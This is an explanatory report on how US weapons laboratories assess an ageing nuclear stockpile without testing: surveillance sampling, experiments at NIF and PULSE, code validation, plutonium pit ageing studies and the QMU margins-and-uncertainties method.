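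According to GAO, the laboratory directors expressed concern in every annual assessment from fiscal 2006 to 2010 about the direction of surveillance and the small number of tests. The commander of Strategic Command reported similar concerns in 2009 and 2010. By then NNSA had reviewed the programme four times, and the last review, a draft from October 2010, found that the agency had not carried out most of the earlier recommendations.

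NNSA then appointed a senior adviser for surveillance and set up a formal procedure for deciding which tests to run. The laboratories now state what they need, the plants check whether they can provide it, and a committee settles conflicts. The adviser also resolved a dispute between the laboratories and plants over safety standards for a toxic chemical. The dispute had caused a backlog in one important component test.

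From 2007 NNSA also put more emphasis on testing components and materials, which it expected to be better at detecting the effects of age. It planned about 30 scans of one nuclear component in fiscal 2012 with a new computed tomography tool, which images the inside of a part. NNSA had expected to finish trials of the new approach by 2012, but that date had slipped to 2018. By 2012 it was also choosing warheads for laboratory tests "either randomly or specifically". Deliberately choosing a suspect warhead is a good way to investigate a known problem, but the sampling formula applies only to random choices. The plan to test 11 random warheads a year predates these changes, so it may not describe what NNSA does today.

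### Flaws that every warhead shares

The calculations so far apply only if inspectors always recognise a defect when they see one. If they recognise it with probability *d*, the chance of missing it becomes (1 − *pd*)ⁿ. If 10% of the warheads have a defect and inspectors recognise it half the time, 22 inspections would miss it 32% of the time instead of 10%.

A design flaw is present in every warhead of a type, so *p* is 1 and any sample will contain it. The chance of finding it then depends on *d*. If the flaw makes a radar fail in the cold, engineers will probably discover it the first time they cool one down. But a flaw in the nuclear explosive package may have no visible sign. If the mistake is in the drawings, every part can match them exactly and have no cracks or corrosion. Flight tests cannot expose such a flaw either, because Pantex removes the nuclear material first. For a flaw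 like this, *d* is close to zero, and opening more warheads does not help.

CRS's *Nuclear Weapons Production Capability Issues*, a 1998 report to Congress, noted that warheads sometimes have design or production flaws that nobody discovers until many years after deployment. A better understanding of possible accidents can also reveal a weakness in a warhead that has not changed. The report also noted that as the number of warhead types falls, a problem with one type affects a larger share of the stockpile.

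Johnson and colleagues recorded that the laboratories had found some problems through underground nuclear tests. Since 1992, the laboratories have had to look for hidden flaws in the nuclear package by understanding its physics well enough to recognise when a design is wrong, even if every part is exactly as the designer intended.

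## Gathering physics evidence without a nuclear explosion

A laboratory must know how a warhead would behave if detonated to recognise flaws that inspection cannot reveal. A modern warhead works in stages. High explosive squeezes the plutonium pit, a fission chain reaction starts in the compressed plutonium, and X-rays from this first stage, called the primary, carry energy to the secondary.

In *Stockpile Stewardship at Los Alamos*, Webster (2012), who then ran the laboratory's weapons physics, listed experiments with ordinary explosives as the tools for studying the early stages of this sequence. For the nuclear stages, he listed the old underground tests and two machines that create extreme conditions in a very small space, the National Ignition Facility (NIF) at Livermore and Sandia's Z machine. Only the old tests ran the whole sequence, so the laboratories rely on computer simulation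 to combine results from the other experiments.

### The archive of past tests

The archive covers 194 tests from before the 1958 moratorium and 860 from 1961 to 1992. The early records are mostly fireball photographs, seismic readings, chemical analysis of the debris and measurements of how fast the nuclear reaction grew. Later tests produced much more data. Engineers lowered the device and a rack of instruments down a hole 200 to 700 metres deep, then filled the hole to contain the explosion. Radiation from the device travelled along pipes to detectors, which sent signals up cables. Designers also placed small amounts of chosen materials at various points in the device, where neutrons transformed them. Crews later drilled down to recover samples, which chemists used to work out how the device had performed.

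The official who coordinates the annual assessment at Los Alamos National Laboratory calls the classified library that holds these records the assessment's "starting point every year". Before the pandemic, more than 100 of the laboratory's weapons scientists and engineers commonly used the records in a single day.

But the archive only holds data on questions that somebody thought to ask before 1992. One of Webster's slides is titled "Past Nuclear Tests May Not Answer Many of Our Questions Today". During the testing era the United States replaced its weapons after 10 to 15 years, so designers had little reason to study ageing. Measurement quality also varies. JASON, an independent group of scientists that advises the government, reviewed the test data for a study of plutonium. *Pit Lifetime* (Hemley, Meiron and colleagues, 2007), the public version of that review, found that the old instruments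 had measured some critical quantities to within 1 to 3%. But the accuracy had changed over the years, and the laboratories had to establish the true errors long afterwards. This will become harder, since Webster expected everyone with real experience of designing and running underground tests to have retired by 2025.

### Implosions without a chain reaction

Laboratories can still test how the explosive drives the metal inwards. In a hydrodynamic experiment, they detonate high explosive around a mock-up of the primary that has another metal in place of the plutonium. The experiment is called hydrodynamic because solid metal flows like a liquid under such pressure.

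Engineers measure the motion mainly with pins and X-ray pictures. They can put about 500 pins inside the mock-up, each of which gives an electrical or optical signal when the moving metal strikes it. The timing of the signals gives the speed and symmetry of the implosion. At Los Alamos's Dual-Axis Radiographic Hydrodynamic Test facility, an accelerator fires electrons into a target to make an X-ray pulse intense enough to pass through the dense metal and short enough that the metal's motion doesn't blur the picture. The laboratories use these experiments to check their codes, investigate significant findings and assess replacement parts.

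Energy Secretary Chris Wright appears to have meant this kind of work when he explained President Trump's testing order on Fox News in November 2025. Losey (2025) reported in *Experts* that Wright described "non-critical explosions" that would show whether the other parts of a weapon "deliver the appropriate geometry" for a nuclear explosion.

A substitute metal can't reproduce all of plutonium's behavior. Plutonium has several crystal forms, and its volume differs by nearly 20% between the form used in most pits and the denser one that is stable at room temperature. To study the real metal, the laboratories need subcritical experiments, in which high explosive compresses plutonium without starting a self-sustaining chain reaction. They conduct them underground at PULSE, which the Nevada National Security Site describes as the only place in the country for such experiments with weapons-relevant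 quantities of plutonium.

NNSA carried out the first experiment in a series called Nimble with Livermore on 14 May 2024 (NNSA, 2024). Los Alamos planned another experiment for early 2026 using Cygnus, a pair of X-ray sources at PULSE. The experiment's designer, Candace Joggerst, told Los Alamos National Laboratory that weapon designers have no other opportunity to get such data on plutonium.

A subcritical experiment stops before the nuclear part begins, so it can't directly measure how a chain reaction would grow. The existing machines also leave a gap in the data just before that point. NNSA (2020) promised Congress in a letter that a new facility at the site, Enhanced Capabilities for Subcritical Experiments, would image plutonium "in the final stages of implosion" and measure neutrons. The facility's main X-ray machine, Scorpius, is behind schedule. In *Plutonium Aging* (2026), JASON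 urged NNSA to start experiments there before fiscal 2030 if possible, and by fiscal 2035 at the latest.

### Fusion at the National Ignition Facility

The National Ignition Facility provides new data on nuclear burning. Its 192 laser beams heat the inside of a small container, filling it with X-rays that compress a capsule of deuterium and tritium, two forms of hydrogen, until they fuse. In 2022 the facility first produced more fusion energy than the lasers had delivered to the target. It produced a record 8.6 megajoules from 2.08 megajoules of laser light on 7 April 2025, according to Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory (2026). The facility still didn't gain energy overall, because the laser system uses far more energy than reaches the target.

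About two kilograms of TNT would release 8.6 megajoules. A one-kiloton explosion releases about half a million times as much. Webster called the step from a NIF capsule to a weapon "a huge challenge", because it requires models of the physics that hold at both scales. He was particularly interested in boosting, in which fusion inside the primary increases its fission yield. He expected a national research effort to greatly improve predictions of boosting by 2020, but thought it unlikely to settle every issue.

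Physicists can also use NIF to measure individual properties of materials, without imitating a whole weapon. One such property is opacity, or how strongly a material blocks X-rays. Earlier opacity measurements on the Z machine gave unexpected results, and Brunton (2026) reported in *National Ignition Facility Update* that NIF teams were checking them with a new instrument. If two very different machines produce the same results, an error in one of them is a less likely explanation. Livermore has also developed a way to measure the temperature of plutonium under extreme pressure, which previous experiments could not do.

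A fusion shot can also serve as a source of neutrons. On 1 October 2025, Livermore exposed gram-sized samples of plutonium to neutrons from a 3.6-megajoule shot to learn whether the material would survive the radiation from a nearby nuclear explosion, such as an enemy's defensive weapon. Some samples came from an old pit for the W87-0 missile warhead and others from a newly made pit for the W87-1, which Livermore is working to certify. The experiment provides direct evidence of how the plutonium responds to neutrons, but doesn't show that the W87-1 would produce its intended yield.

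Debris has damaged NIF's final optics, so Livermore has temporarily cut the maximum laser energy from 2.2 megajoules to 1.9. In February 2026 Brunton, NIF's director, planned to return to 2.05 megajoules that summer and to consider 2.2 in the following fiscal year. He blamed funding delays for the failure to deal with the risk in time. NNSA (2026) has since approved the next stage of an upgrade to 2.6 megajoules. Livermore expects the upgrade to produce fusion yields above 30 megajoules from 2032, if it is funded.

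### From fitted codes to measured physics

Weapon designers used computer codes throughout the testing era but did not expect them to work from physics alone. Goodwin and Juzaitis (2006), in *National Certification Methodology for the Nuclear Weapons Stockpile*, recalled that many of the models in those codes were incomplete or inaccurate, and that computers limited the calculations designers could run. Designers therefore inserted "ad-hoc multipliers", which Webster called "knobs", to make the results match nuclear tests and other experiments.

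A code adjusted in this way worked well for a new weapon that resembled the tested ones. It was best at interpolation, or estimating what happens between tested cases. Designers asked for another test when conditions were different, such as for a different type of weapon.

Suppose, for example, that a device's output is the sum of two effects, which contribute 60 and 40 units. The code correctly gives 40 for the second effect but only 50 for the first. A designer who knows from a test that the total should be 100 multiplies the second effect by 1.25, raising it to 50, so that the code matches the test. The two errors cancel in the tested device but may not in a modified one. If the second effect doubles, the true output is 140, but the code gives 150. If the first effect doubles instead, the true output is 160, but the code still gives 150.

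The stewardship programme aims to replace the multipliers with physics that somebody has measured. In outline, validation goes like this:

1. Physicists measure the ingredients separately, such as a metal's density under pressure, its opacity, and how often neutrons react with its nuclei. These values go into the code in place of fitted ones.
2. Programmers check that the code solves its equations correctly. They run problems with known answers and divide the simulated object into smaller and smaller cells until the result stops changing.
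3. The designers predict the outcome of a new experiment, with an uncertainty, before anyone fires it, and then compare the prediction with the measurements.
4. They run the code on archived nuclear tests, keeping its settings the same from one test to the next.
5. From the successes and failures, they decide over what range of conditions they can trust the code.

Work at NIF is a public example of the third step. NIF's capsules contain a thin layer of tungsten, which keeps the fuel from heating too early. Simulations suggested that the layer's sharp edges helped the capsule material mix with the fuel and spoil the reaction. Livermore tried capsules in which the amount of tungsten rises and falls gradually. Two experiments with the new capsules produced up to 2.2 times as many neutrons as the closest comparable one with the old design, according to *Учёные увеличили выход термоядерной реакции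 на установке NIF в 2,2 раза* (2026), an article on the Russian technology site ixbt.com.

That counts in favour of the simulations, though the size of the improvement is uncertain. In February 2025 the new design yielded only 5 megajoules, compared with the record 8.6 megajoules in April from about the same laser energy. Livermore attributes the higher April yield to a better-made target and better laser delivery. When the yield is this sensitive to small imperfections, even a code with correct physics can predict it badly.

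The fourth step is the only one that checks a simulation against a full-scale nuclear explosion, and the strength of that evidence depends on whether the designers had already adjusted the code to fit the result. Suppose a correct code would match a given test 95% of the time, allowing for measurement error, and a wrong one would match by luck 20% of the time. If the designers had never seen the result, a match would raise the probability that the code is correct from 50% to 83%. But if they had adjusted a parameter until the code agreed with the test, a wrong code would match almost as often as a correct one, so the match would barely change the probability.

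Agreement with past tests can still be evidence after tuning. If the designers fix one multiplier using one test and the same setting then reproduces 49 others, those 49 matches are real evidence. If they change the setting for each test, they have only fitted the model to results they already knew. Known results can also influence the work without any multipliers, because a physicist who must choose between two plausible models of a metal may prefer the one that gives the known result. After decades of reanalysis, there can't be many important tests whose results would surprise anyone at the laboratories, so it is hard to hold some back for a blind check.

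New experiments can reveal errors in a simulation code because nobody knows their results in advance, but they cover either the stages before the nuclear explosion or a minute amount of fusion. Records of past nuclear tests cover the full explosion, but the designers already know what happened. The laboratories have to combine both kinds of evidence to justify trusting a simulation of a whole warhead, and their case is strongest for warheads similar to those the United States tested.

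Goodwin and Juzaitis, who were senior weapons managers at Livermore and Los Alamos, thought better codes had "strong potential" to improve confidence in extrapolation beyond past tests, though they presented this as a hope. Ageing and refurbishment move warheads away from the tested designs, so the laboratories can't avoid extrapolating altogether, but they can try to limit how far they extrapolate.

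More computing power lets designers simulate objects in three dimensions with much smaller cells, which reduces numerical error. It does not correct wrong inputs, such as an inaccurate value for a metal's strength. El Capitan, Livermore's newest supercomputer, performs 1.809 quintillion calculations a second on the standard benchmark. Tom's Hardware's *China retains fastest supercomputer in the world crown* (2026) ranked it second in the world that November, behind China's LineShine.

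Livermore has documented some uses of machine learning in fusion research and laser maintenance, but does not present them as part of the annual assessment. A team from the three laboratories built a system that uses a specially trained language model to turn a designer's drawing and written request into input files for a physics code. In a demonstration, the system ran thousands of simulations and produced a new fusion capsule design. The physics code still calculates the results, so validating it matters as much as before. NIF staff also use AI to search more than 98,000 old problem logs when equipment fails.

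### How plutonium ages

Plutonium is radioactive, so every pit slowly changes from within. When a plutonium-239 nucleus decays, it turns into uranium and emits a particle that becomes a helium atom. The recoil knocks nearby atoms out of place. Over time, the helium collects in tiny bubbles and damage builds up in the metal, though many displaced atoms settle back into position through a process called annealing. The laboratories have to determine when the remaining changes would spoil the primary's performance.

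Scientists can accurately calculate how a pit's composition changes with age. About 0.5% of the metal in a new pit is plutonium-241, which has a half-life of 14.4 years and decays into americium, a poorer fuel for fission. About three quarters of it decays within 30 years. Plutonium-239 decays far more slowly, losing only about 0.14% in 50 years. Hemley and colleagues estimated that pits would last from several hundred to over a thousand years if only composition mattered.

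Damage to the metal is harder to predict, and the laboratories needed older plutonium than anyone had. Arms Control Wonk (2006) reported that NNSA, in planning a new pit factory, had extrapolated from 42-year-old pits to estimate that pits would last at least 45 to 60 years.

The laboratories made some samples by accelerated ageing, mixing in plutonium-238, which decays about 275 times as fast as plutonium-239. A sample with 5% plutonium-238 undergoes decays about fifteen times as fast as pure plutonium-239, so it accumulates a century's worth in about seven years. GAO's *Plutonium Pit Aging* (2024) put the oldest natural samples at 65 years, while artificial ones could approximate 150 years or more. If the artificial samples accurately reproduce natural ageing, the laboratories can interpolate to the age of 100 instead of extrapolating to it.

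The main weakness of the method is that artificially aged plutonium may not match plutonium that has aged naturally. The extra decays in the artificial samples release heat, and the damage has much less time to repair itself. The laboratories kept samples at different temperatures to try to match this repair, called annealing, in a real pit. JASON found that the density and strength of natural and artificial samples changed in similar ways, and that the laboratories had accounted well for the different mix of isotopes.

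The laboratories estimated pit lifetimes in 2006 by combining this work with simulations and results from old underground tests that had used pits of various ages. They defined a pit's lifetime as the age at which uncertainty about the primary's performance would grow to equal its margin above failure. They put the minimum lifetime of most types at 85 years or more. JASON judged that most types of primary had credible minimum lifetimes of more than 100 years. For the others, the laboratories had proposed or begun measures to offset the effects of aging.

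JASON found no sign in the test data of an ageing mechanism that would harm primaries within a century. But no test can have used a pit older than 47 years, because the first plutonium device exploded in 1945 and the last American test was in 1992. For older pits, the estimates depend on experiments with samples and on the codes.

Radiation can make metals in reactors swell as empty spaces form inside them, and researchers had worried that pits would do the same. The experiments found no such swelling in aged plutonium of the relevant kind, and theoretical calculations suggested that it would never occur. The evidence on strength was less complete. Plutonium gets stronger with age when researchers pull it slowly, but an implosion deforms it extremely fast, and JASON considered the relevance of the slow measurements unclear.

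The century figure also applies only to the plutonium. NNSA's *Studies Show Plutonium Degradation in U.S. Nuclear Weapons Will Not Affect Reliability* (2006) noted that explosives and other organic materials also age, that metal parts corrode, and that surveillance may find unrelated defects. A warhead could therefore need major repairs long before its plutonium needed replacing.

JASON was more cautious in a short letter of November 2019, which NNSA later sent to Congress. By then, researchers had found age-related changes in both naturally and artificially aged samples. The assessments still showed no impending problem, but JASON warned that the codes "could be out of their domain of validity" when applied to aged pits, meaning that nobody had shown they worked in the conditions for which the laboratories were now using them. It also said that the laboratories had not given ageing studies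 enough priority over the past decade, and urged NNSA to restore pit production as quickly as possible.

NNSA accepted the findings and gave Congress a ten-year research plan in September 2021. JASON reviewed the first five years of that research in its latest study, dated March 2026. The research had shown gradual changes in plutonium's properties, but none that cast doubt on how weapons would perform now. The public summary gives no new lifetime in years, so it neither confirms nor withdraws the 2006 figure of a century.

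NNSA released that summary on 7 August 2026 (Liang, 2026, *Scientists Find Plutonium Pits Are 'Aging Slowly'*) but kept the full study secret. The Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, argued in *Unredacted Congressional Study Undermines NNSA Rationale for Nuclear Core Production* (2026) that the findings undercut NNSA's claim that it urgently needs new pits. The findings do weaken any argument based on present deterioration. But JASON also recommended establishing pit production in case ageing causes problems later, and building the capacity takes many years.

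JASON also warned that analysts sometimes use statistics to search for signs of ageing in historical data that was not collected for that purpose. Old and new pits may also differ in how they were made or how well they were measured, so an apparent effect of age could have another cause, or these differences could hide a real one. JASON called some of these analyses "difficult, and risky" and asked for rigorous outside review before officials use them in major decisions.

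The laboratories are due to deliver updated assessments for each weapon type by fiscal 2030. If Scorpius is not working until the mid-2030s, they will have to complete those assessments without its pictures of plutonium in the last moments of an implosion.

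## Measuring how far a warhead is from failure

A simulation can estimate how an ageing warhead would perform, but a laboratory director must still decide whether the estimate leaves enough room for error. During the testing era, experienced weapon designers settled such questions largely by judgement, backed by nuclear tests. In 2001 Los Alamos and Livermore began developing a common method called quantification of margins and uncertainties, or QMU. The margin is the distance between expected performance and the point of failure, and the uncertainty is how wrong the laboratories could be about that distance.

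The laboratories also needed to show that their research was useful. In their review of the method for JASON, *Quantifications of Margins and Uncertainties (QMU)*, Eardley, Abarbanel and colleagues (2005) recalled that many people had seen the laboratories' early stewardship science as "a giant sandbox" with little connection to problems in the stockpile. A method that ranked the doubts about each warhead would help managers decide which experiments to pay for.

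### From a list of failures to a ratio

Goodwin and Juzaitis set out the method in 2003 on behalf of the two design laboratories. A group of experts first follows the warhead's operation step by step and lists every credible way it could fail. This "watch list" includes effects of age, such as corroded metal and cracked explosive, as well as redesigned parts, new manufacturing processes and mistakes in the original design. The experts add to it as they learn more.

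The experts then pick out the critical stages of the warhead's operation and define a performance gate for each. A gate is the range that a physical quantity must fall within for the warhead to work. It can have an upper limit as well as a lower one.

Analysts use simulations, experiments and archived test data to estimate the margin at each gate, which is the distance from the expected value to the nearest limit. They also estimate the uncertainty, because the real value may be worse, and the real limit closer, than estimated. They divide the margin by the uncertainty to get the confidence ratio, which must exceed one at every gate and for every failure mode.

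If the ratio exceeds one, the lowest credible value is above the highest credible threshold. The National Research Council's *Use of the QMU Methodology*, part of a 2008 review that Congress requested, calls this gap "white space". Goodwin and Juzaitis wanted the margin to exceed the uncertainty "significantly", but GAO pointed out in 2006 that they had not defined the word.

The National Research Council illustrates the calculation with a detonator that needs 100 volts, give or take 5, and a firing system that supplies 150 volts, give or take 10. The margin is 50 volts and the total uncertainty is 15, so the ratio of margin to uncertainty is 3.3. Engineers can measure all of these numbers on a test bench, but they have to estimate the corresponding numbers for much of the nuclear explosive package.

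If a ratio is too low, a laboratory can alter the warhead to increase the margin or do research to reduce the uncertainty. It can also track the ratio over time. For example, designers can decide when to replace a warhead's gas bottle by calculating how the ratio falls as the gas ages.

A change that increases the margin can also increase the uncertainty by taking the warhead further from the designs the United States tested. Suppose a part has a margin of 30 and an uncertainty of 10. If a redesign raises the margin to 40 and the uncertainty to 16, the ratio of margin to uncertainty falls from 3.0 to 2.5. Eardley and colleagues found that the laboratories had concentrated on reducing uncertainties and seemed to assume they could study margins separately.

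### The petrol engine and the cliff

Eardley and colleagues explained the method using a petrol engine, in which a spark ignites fuel to release energy. Once the spark is strong enough, a stronger one makes almost no difference to the energy released. If the spark is too weak, the fuel doesn't burn. A graph of energy released against spark strength is therefore almost flat for strong sparks and drops steeply where they become too weak. Weapon designers call this drop a cliff.

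Engineers normally estimate the effect of an error by multiplying its size by the rate at which the output changes:

δR ≈ (dR/dx) × δx

Here R is the output, x is the input and δ means a small change. This is ordinary error propagation, and it works if the slope dR/dx stays roughly constant over the range of the error. Suppose the spark normally has 100 units of energy, and the engine loses 0.1% of its output for each unit below that. The formula predicts that a spark of 60 units would reduce the output by only 4%. But if the fuel needs 70 units to ignite, the engine produces nothing. An engineer who only took measurements near 100 couldn't know about the threshold at 70.

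Designers therefore have to find the edge of the cliff and work out how far from it the device operates. This is difficult because close to the edge the result can depend strongly on other conditions, such as the temperature or the mixture of fuel and air, and may even vary by chance. Eardley and colleagues did not know how much chance affects a nuclear weapon's performance, because the United States had never run a uniform series of tests that would show it. Simulations also become chaotic near a cliff. Laboratory staff told the reviewers that this was a good indication that a cliff was close, but it also makes the simulated results there less trustworthy.

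Once the fuel in an engine has ignited, the strength of the spark no longer matters, so an engineer can treat ignition as a gate that the engine either passes or fails. The laboratories first treated a weapon's gates the same way, as a series of independent pass-or-fail checks. Eardley and colleagues warned that this might be too simple, since a stage that barely passes may leave the next one closer to failure. In that case, analysts would have to simulate the sequence from end to end.

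### Four ratios for the same engine

Suppose again that the spark nominally has 100 units of energy and the fuel needs 70. The spark could be 6 units weaker than the engineers think, and the threshold could be 8 units higher. The confidence ratio depends on how the engineers combine these two uncertainties.

If the errors are independent, both are unlikely to be at their worst at once, so engineers usually take the square root of the sum of their squares, which gives √(6² + 8²) = 10. A more cautious engineer would allow for both errors at full size and add them to get 14.

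The engineers must also choose a definition of margin. It can be the nominal value minus the threshold, which is 30 here, but Eardley and colleagues subtracted the uncertainty too.

| Method of combining the uncertainties | Total uncertainty | Ratio, with margin as nominal minus threshold | Ratio, with the uncertainty also subtracted from the margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Root-sum-square | 10 | 30 ÷ 10 = 3.0 | 20 ÷ 10 = 2.0 |
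| Addition | 14 | 30 ÷ 14 = 2.1 | 16 ÷ 14 = 1.1 |

All four ratios describe the same engine. The two definitions of margin are equally strict as long as everyone knows which one is in use, because the ratio in the last column is always exactly one lower and its pass mark is zero instead of one. The choice between adding the uncertainties and taking their root-sum-square matters more, because the right choice depends on whether the errors are independent. Livermore officials showed GAO how they had combined the uncertainties for one failure mode of the W80 cruise-missile warhead, but said that the scientific support for their method was limited.

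### How likely is failure?

To convert a confidence ratio into a probability of failure, analysts need to know how likely errors of different sizes are. Suppose the spark's distance above the threshold averages 30. If it follows a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 10, failure requires a drop of three standard deviations, which has a probability of about 0.13%.

A Lorentzian distribution also has a single central peak, but large errors are much more common. If it falls to half its peak height 10 units from the centre, the probability of failure is about 10%, even though the ratio is 3.0 in both cases. To reduce that probability to 0.13%, the margin would have to be more than 200 times the 10-unit scale.

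A real spark cannot vary that much, so the Lorentzian is an extreme case. But many real systems fail more often than a normal distribution predicts. Eardley and colleagues compared the long tail with the everyday chance that something is "broken". An engine maker could distinguish the two cases with a few dozen trials, since an engine that fails 10% of the time has only about a 1% chance of passing 44 trials in a row. The weapons laboratories can't run such trials on a nuclear explosive package.

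The laboratories respond by treating the uncertainty as a bound that covers every credible error, with no tail beyond it. The National Research Council objected that a tail might still exist and that it was hard to prove any bound was wide enough. The estimates of uncertainty are also uncertain, which the laboratories accepted and gave as their reason for wanting a ratio well above one.

These doubts grow when a weapon has to pass many gates. A device with ten independent gates would pass all of them about 98.7% of the time if each had a 0.13% chance of failure, but only about a third of the time if each had a 10% chance. Los Alamos and Livermore officials told GAO that they check that the margin exceeds the uncertainty for each critical factor, but do not calculate an overall probability or ratio for the nuclear explosive package. NNSA's Science Council reported in 2004 that it had seen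 no evidence of a method, even in principle, for turning a set of margins and uncertainties into an overall probability.

A single probability of success, even a correct one, doesn't show whether some warheads are faulty or scientists are unsure about all of them. The National Research Council gave the example of a device with a 90% chance of working. If inconsistent manufacturing makes 10% of the devices faulty, using two gives a 99% chance that at least one will work. But if the devices are almost identical and scientists are only 90% sure of the properties of the material in all of them, either every device works or none does, so using a second one doesn't help. For a nuclear stockpile, a 10% chance that every warhead of a type will fail is a much more serious problem than a 10% share of faulty warheads. The council suggested that the laboratories report how confident they are in each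 possible success rate, a format that risk analysts call "probability of frequency".

### Gates at Los Alamos, failure modes at Livermore

The two design laboratories agree on the basic method but begin their analyses differently. Los Alamos analysts start with the sequence of events in a working explosion, identify its critical points, and ask what range of conditions each one needs. Livermore analysts start with things that could go wrong, such as an aged material or a redesigned detonator, and trace their effects through a "tree" of the warhead's functions.

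Each approach could miss something that the other would catch. A Livermore list based on known problems might omit a stage that has never had one. Los Alamos would include that stage, but its analysts could overlook an unusual cause of failure there, such as a crack that forms only in old explosive. Eardley and colleagues recommended a formal process for relating the laboratories' gates and failure modes to each other for every warhead type.

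The laboratories also estimated uncertainty differently. According to the National Research Council's *Comparison and Contrast of the Use of QMU*, Los Alamos concentrated on varying the inputs to a simulation of one weapon and seeing how much the calculated yield changed. Livermore tried to build a single model that would explain test results from many designs. Varying the inputs shows the effect of imprecise data, but it can't reveal an error in the code. Livermore's method is more likely to expose such an error.

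The two laboratories also disagreed about how to present the results. Livermore officials showed GAO a single confidence ratio for a key failure mode of the W80. Los Alamos officials, who were working on the W76 missile warhead, preferred not to calculate one for each gate because they worried that the Defense Department might think the method was more formal than it was.

In the 2007 annual assessment, Livermore defined "uncertainty" as one standard deviation and Los Alamos defined it as two. For the engine in the example, Livermore's definition would give an uncertainty of 10 and a ratio of 3.0, while Los Alamos's would give 20 and 1.5. The laboratories also set different minimum yields for the primary, a weapon's first stage. Livermore required a yield high enough for the whole weapon to deliver more than 90% of its total yield, and Los Alamos more than 80%. Anyone who compared their ratios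 without knowing about these differences could easily have misjudged which warheads were closest to failure.

NNSA defended the differences as a benefit of having two design laboratories, since scientists have more confidence in an answer they have reached in two ways. The National Research Council agreed that competing methods could be useful, but it had seen no organised attempt to compare them at any of the laboratories. It also saw no benefit in defining the same words differently.

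The laboratories also disagreed about Sandia's part in QMU. Los Alamos and Livermore officials told GAO that QMU applied only to the nuclear explosive package, because Sandia could test its components often enough to use ordinary statistics. Sandia officials replied that they could not afford that many tests of every component. They also had to certify that components would work in the conditions of a nuclear explosion, which they could not reproduce. They said they had long used their own version of QMU but had been left out when the other two laboratories developed theirs.

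### Expert judgement inside the numbers

The ratio depends on expert judgement, because experts choose the failure modes and gates that go into it. Goodwin and Juzaitis defined a gate's limits as the range over which an expert can supply "convincing evidence" that the weapon will meet its requirements. Livermore officials told GAO that they used judgement to decide what to include because there was no single definition of a threshold for failure.

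Experts also have to say how confident they are in an uncertainty range. Eardley and colleagues thought it was generally possible to tell whether an estimate was closer to a 65%, 90% or 99% confidence level. The level can greatly change the estimated chance of failure. Suppose an expert says that the engine's margin is 30, give or take 10, and the errors follow a normal distribution. The chance of failure is about 0.25% if the expert is 65% sure of that range, but practically zero if the expert is 99% sure.

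Computer simulations also depend on this judgement. To see how much a result might vary, analysts run a code thousands of times with different inputs, but they choose which inputs to vary and how far. In the calculations presented to the National Research Council, they treated every value within a chosen range as equally likely. The spread of the results therefore partly reflected their choices, and it would almost certainly have been wider if they had varied more inputs. The codes still contained four adjustable "knobs", which the council called the largest gap in scientific understanding of a nuclear explosion.

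Eardley and colleagues suggested judging the experts by their record, by counting the nuclear tests that had surprised their planners, either because the yield was unexpected or because a device produced a nuclear yield when it shouldn't have. From informal conversations with laboratory staff, they guessed that about 24 of nearly 1,200 tests had been surprises, or 2%. The official total is 1,054 tests, which would make it 2.3%. They had not searched the records, and suggested that a historian from outside the weapons programme do so and publish the result.

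They thought 2% was probably too high for today's warheads, which designers have studied more carefully than earlier ones. Some of the surprising tests had also deliberately explored uncertain physics. But the record could also overstate the experts' reliability, because they are now judging warheads older than any the United States tested, without new tests to correct them.

The reviewers compared this with the Space Shuttle. NASA once put the chance of a fatal crash at 1 in 100,000, but the actual rate was between 1 and 2 in 100. An estimate based on the history of space launches might have given as much as 10 in 100, too pessimistic but far closer. Eardley and colleagues wanted any public statement about the stockpile's reliability to allow for this kind of human error.

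Designers had mixed feelings about the new method, QMU. Some feared that expert judgement would be lost, and some senior designers thought their younger colleagues were relying on simulations instead of understanding the old tests. Some of the younger ones worried that QMU would have them searching endlessly for precise answers to badly framed questions. The National Research Council concluded that QMU would depend on expert judgement for the foreseeable future, and urged the laboratories to keep enough good weapon designers.

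### What the reviews criticised and what changed

All the reviewers supported QMU but thought it was unfinished. Eardley and colleagues found that NNSA officials, laboratory managers and scientists understood it differently. Eardley's group asked the weapons chiefs at the two design laboratories to write a new and authoritative definition. It also wanted the laboratories to set up a formal process for finding every cliff and to use the same method for every warhead.

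In 2006 GAO found that NNSA had not fully carried out the earlier recommendations. Livermore and Los Alamos were drafting a new paper on QMU without Sandia. GAO also criticized how NNSA measured progress. NNSA had told Congress that QMU was 10% complete at the end of fiscal 2004 and would be 100% complete by 2010, but officials could not document how they arrived at these figures. One admitted that the percentages were "not very meaningful" and said NNSA had produced the annual target because the White House budget office wanted some goals in that form.

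GAO recommended that all three laboratories agree on a written description of the method and meet regularly to discuss it. It also called for an integrated plan, annual technical reviews and measurable targets. NNSA accepted the need for a common approach and clearer milestones, but replied that the laboratories were already using QMU effectively and that the two design laboratories agreed well enough to continue. It saw no reason to extend the method to Sandia. GAO still recommended including Sandia because it faced some of the same problems.

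By the time of the National Research Council's review, the design laboratories had set up a joint group to agree on definitions, measures and failure modes. Each laboratory and NNSA were also drafting guidance, but none had finished. Sandia's *Toward a More Rigorous Application of Margins and Uncertainties* (Diegert, Klenke and colleagues, 2007) set out a framework covering a weapon's whole life cycle. In its fiscal 2007 evaluation of Livermore (*FY2007 LLNL PER*), NNSA credited the laboratory with applying QMU much more consistently in that year's assessment. Congress was not fully satisfied and gave NNSA $15 million in the fiscal 2008 budget to address "significant systemic gaps" in how it certified the stockpile.

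### How the laboratories use QMU

The method had already affected decisions about particular warheads. Eardley and colleagues reported ratios between 2 and 10 for most of the failure modes that the laboratories had studied, though the public report does not give the individual figures. The ratio was unsatisfactory for at least one component, so the laboratory changed the design to raise it. The change caused a small and acceptable reduction in the ratio of another part.

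The W88 submarine missile warhead is a public example. According to the National Research Council's *QMU and the Annual Assessment Review*, the warhead's designers wanted a high yield for its weight, which left a small margin in the primary. A QMU analysis led Los Alamos to make two design changes that it expected to increase this margin. Los Alamos also told the council that QMU had allowed it to close a significant finding investigation open for nine years.

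In the annual assessment, the laboratories at first applied QMU narrowly. Their 2007 reports explicitly used it only to assess whether each warhead's primary would produce enough energy to drive the secondary. For this measure, the laboratories calculated uncertainty bands with QMU instead of relying mainly on expert judgement, as they had before. They had not yet applied the method to safety, security or human factors. A Sandia representative said his laboratory was "one percent QMU-ized" in the summer of 2007. The council recommended reporting margins and uncertainties for every critical gate.

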